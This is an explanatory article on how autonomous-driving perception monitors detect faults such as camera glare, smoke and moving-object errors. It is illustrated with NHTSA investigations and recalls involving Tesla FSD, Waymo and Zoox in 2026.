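Another check compares each estimate with the previous one. If a bus drives into view and its features become the largest group, the estimate jumps from 10 to 25 pixels in one frame, which is easy to detect. But the next estimate matches the wrong one before it, so the check can detect the error only in the frame where the jump occurs.

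The estimate may not jump at all if the bus starts from a standstill. While the bus is parked, its 60 features shift by 10 pixels like the rest of the street. As it pulls away, their shift changes by perhaps half a pixel per frame, and the estimate follows the larger group in small steps. Gentle braking or acceleration by the camera's own car would look much the same.

### Second sensors and shared causes

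A second sensor can expose an error that is consistent within the first sensor's data, but only if the same cause doesn't affect both. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle in one frame in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss it in one frame in a million. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from smoke that blinds both, both miss it in about one frame in 10,000, a hundred times as often. In those frames both sensors show a clear road, so checking for disagreement between them doesn't detect the failure.

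Whether two sensors fail independently depends on the cause of the failure. When glare affects a camera, radar helps, but a second camera facing the same way helps little. A lorry that fills the view of both a camera and a lidar can cause errors in both sensors' estimates of the car's own motion. Two networks that process images from different cameras can also share a weakness if they were trained on the same data.

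### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also examine the input itself and raise an alarm when it differs from the training data. One common method takes a list of features f from inside the network, together with their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ over the training images, and computes

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

For a single feature with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 9 gives D² = 16. The developer sets the alarm threshold so that only a small share of ordinary images, for example 1 per cent, exceeds it.

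A novelty detector measures how unusual an image is, not whether the output is wrong. An unfamiliar style of building can trigger it while the tracker works correctly. A bus that fills the view may not trigger it, because buses are common in driving data, even though the tracker's estimate follows the bus instead of the street.

A more specific monitor is a classifier trained on labelled examples of fog, glare or dirt to recognise poor visibility. It can ignore harmless novelty, but it may miss conditions that are rare or absent in its training data. It is also a perception model and usually works from the same impaired images.

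### Locating the faulty module

When a check fails, the system has to determine which part is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Carlone and colleagues, 2022) organises such checks in a *diagnostic graph*, which connects modules and their outputs to the tests that involve them. One test might compare the obstacles found by lidar with those found by camera. Another might check that the module estimating the vehicle's motion is tracking enough features. The second test would pass with 100 tracked features even if 60 of them were on a moving bus.

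Suppose a lidar, a camera and a radar each report whether there is an obstacle ahead, and a test compares each pair. The lidar and radar agree, but the camera disagrees with both. The most likely explanation is a faulty camera module, but the results would be the same if the lidar and radar were both wrong. If each module failed independently in 1 per cent of frames, a camera fault alone would be about a hundred times as likely as faults in both the lidar and the radar, but a shared cause of failure in those two could make the double fault more likely.

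*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) takes its basic model from work on computers with several processors, which dates back to the late 1960s. The processors test one another, but several can be wrong in the same way. The paper calls such a group a *consistent fault set*. In one of its examples, two different sets of faults among five processors produce the same test results.

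The one-half limit for features also applies to modules. To identify up to t faulty modules, a system needs at least 2t + 1 modules, so five are enough for two faults but not for three. If all five are wrong in the same way, comparing them reveals no fault.

### Tesla's detector of impaired cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to supervise it and intervene when necessary. It perceives the road only with cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when conditions such as glare or dust impair the cameras and warn the driver.

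The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating this software in October 2024. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The regulator must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

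NHTSA lists nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes it has reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the monitor gave no timely warning.

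The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. In a companion document with the same title, which closed the first stage of the inquiry, NHTSA reports that Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is weaker than saying it would have prevented them, because a driver can receive a better warning and still react too late.

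Six of the nine crashes fall outside even this cautious estimate. NHTSA is concerned about the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated", although in March the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

Tesla has publicly defended its reliance on cameras. According to NHTSA, the company claimed on an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's earlier explanation that Tesla dropped radar because vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). A noisy second sensor can make a combined estimate worse and cause false alarms, but glare and dust don't impair radar the way they impair cameras.

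On 2 July 2026 the regulator sent Tesla 24 detailed requests, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for, among other things:

- the detector's counts of true and false alarms, missed cases and correct silences
- the time between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver receiving an alert
- any conditions of poor visibility that the system cannot recognise
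- the monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024

The first item would give outsiders the detection and false-alarm rates they need to judge the monitor. NHTSA also asked how Tesla had reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether this had led to more missed detections. The regulator wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Making the alert less noticeable reduces the annoyance of false alarms but makes drivers more likely to miss real ones.

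Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, but the letter doesn't describe the document's contents.

Tesla's response was due on 12 August, and the company may ask the regulator to keep parts of it confidential. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, about a crash in October 2026, still describes the inquiry as ongoing.

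### Detected but not avoided

A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so it has to respond safely on its own when it detects a problem. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in the flood recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". By that account, the vehicle detected the hazard but did not respond to it safely.

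Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May. On the day of the incident, it had already used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from faster roads at risk of flooding. This interim remedy works without better perception, but only if Waymo predicts where the flooding will be. The company told Transport Topics that it was working on additional software safeguards. According to the recall report, the final remedy was still in development.

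Despite the restrictions, online videos in May showed two more Waymo vehicles stopped in floodwater, this time in Atlanta, and the company suspended service in six cities, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. The article does not establish whether the vehicles had detected the water before they entered it.

### Smoke and road works

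On 20 June 2026 an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into an active fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and had no traffic cones around it. Zoox says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that the vehicle then braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed under remote guidance from an employee. Zoox identified no injuries and says this is the only such event it has experienced.

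Zoox recalled the software in all 105 affected vehicles. It first strengthened its measures for keeping them away from fires, then released an update on 15 July to improve how they detect and respond to heavy smoke.

The documents don't show what failed. Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" and left the report's field for the cause blank. The hard braking suggests the vehicle eventually detected something, but this could have been the smoke, an object inside it or the fire engines. The vehicle might also have detected the smoke earlier but not treated it as a reason to stop.

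Waymo's recall of 3,871 vehicles over motorway construction zones also covers both failures to detect a hazard and possible failures to respond to one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six incidents in Phoenix in April in which vehicles did not recognise signs closing a ramp. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributes the May incidents to giving other hazards too much priority "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", so the vehicles may have detected the zone and entered it anyway.

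Waymo finished installing new software in June to improve recognition and priorities. In November, California barred its vehicles from motorways after incidents in construction zones, and Waymo halted motorway driving across the US, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then recalled vehicles again over closed lanes. The article doesn't show whether the June update had failed or the new incidents had a different cause.

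NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier Waymo update stopped its vehicles from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents came after the company installed the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. A company can update a whole fleet in days or weeks, but finding out whether the update worked can take months of driving.

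### The regulator's letter on emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about what he called a clear pattern of interference with police and other emergency services. His letter describes vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones (NHTSA, 2026). Morrison calls this a "functional insufficiency" and says emergency scenes are not "rare or extreme 'edge cases'". He asked developers to focus on the problem immediately and promised to meet them by the end of the month.

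A developer who treats smoke as an exception may collect few examples of it, and a monitor trained on those examples will then perform poorly in smoke. Emergency scenes are common but still difficult, because one scene may combine smoke, flashing lights, blocked lanes and people giving hand signals.

Morrison gives no incident count or mileage, so the letter doesn't establish how common such failures are. He also treats the inability to "detect and appropriately respond" as one problem, although flood, smoke and construction incidents may need different fixes. *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA's announcement of the letter, reports that the agency has begun developing performance standards for automated vehicles. A standard test could measure detection and response separately.

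### What the record leaves unknown

Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven as well as the number of crashes. If Tesla's nine crashes happened over 1 billion miles of driving with FSD in poor visibility, the rate would be 0.9 per 100 million miles. Over 10 million miles, it would be 90. Even if the mileage were known, nine crashes would be statistically compatible with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 over the same distance. Tesla also told NHTSA about limits in its data and labelling that the regulator believes could have led to under-reporting, and NHTSA plans to examine six more incidents.

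The list of nine crashes also omits false alarms, failures that did not cause a crash, and any cases in which the detector warned the driver in time to prevent one. The three crashes in nine that the update may have affected are therefore not a detection rate.

The companies' own safety data are more favourable. According to The Straits Times, Waymo says its technology does better than statistically comparable human benchmarks and drastically reduces crashes that cause injuries. That may well be true overall even if the technology is weak in unusual conditions. Suppose one mile in 1,000 has heavy smoke or floodwater, and a vehicle's crash risk there is 20 times its normal risk. Those miles would raise its average crash rate by only about 2 per cent, which a fleet-wide comparison could easily miss.

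Tesla also publishes favourable statistics about FSD. In one post that NHTSA cites, it says that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, which is over 200 million miles a day. But that figure covers the whole fleet and doesn't separate out the miles driven with FSD, or those driven with it in fog or glare. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) alleges "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's data. A fair comparison would need similar roads, weather and types of crash, and the same rules for reporting crashes.

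The records also can't show whether structured outliers from moving objects contributed. NHTSA's account of the Tesla crashes includes vehicles ahead that FSD lost or never detected, but no case of the car mistaking another vehicle's motion for its own. Glare and smoke can remove evidence without producing many wrong measurements that agree with each other.

Another Waymo recall describes a collision at an intersection in May 2026. A Waymo vehicle stopped for an officer who was directing traffic by hand, then moved forward into the collision after passing traffic blocked its view of the officer, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which paraphrases the company's filing. The vehicle had detected the officer and obeyed the first signal, but it apparently stopped following that signal once the officer was out of view.

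Investigators would need a vehicle's internal records to find out whether moving objects had caused errors in its estimate of its own motion. They could compare the motion estimated from its cameras with its wheel and inertial data, and check which parts of the image the estimate was based on. NHTSA has asked Tesla for vehicle logs and video from each crash, including images with the system's annotations, but its questions are about visibility, missed objects and warnings to the driver.
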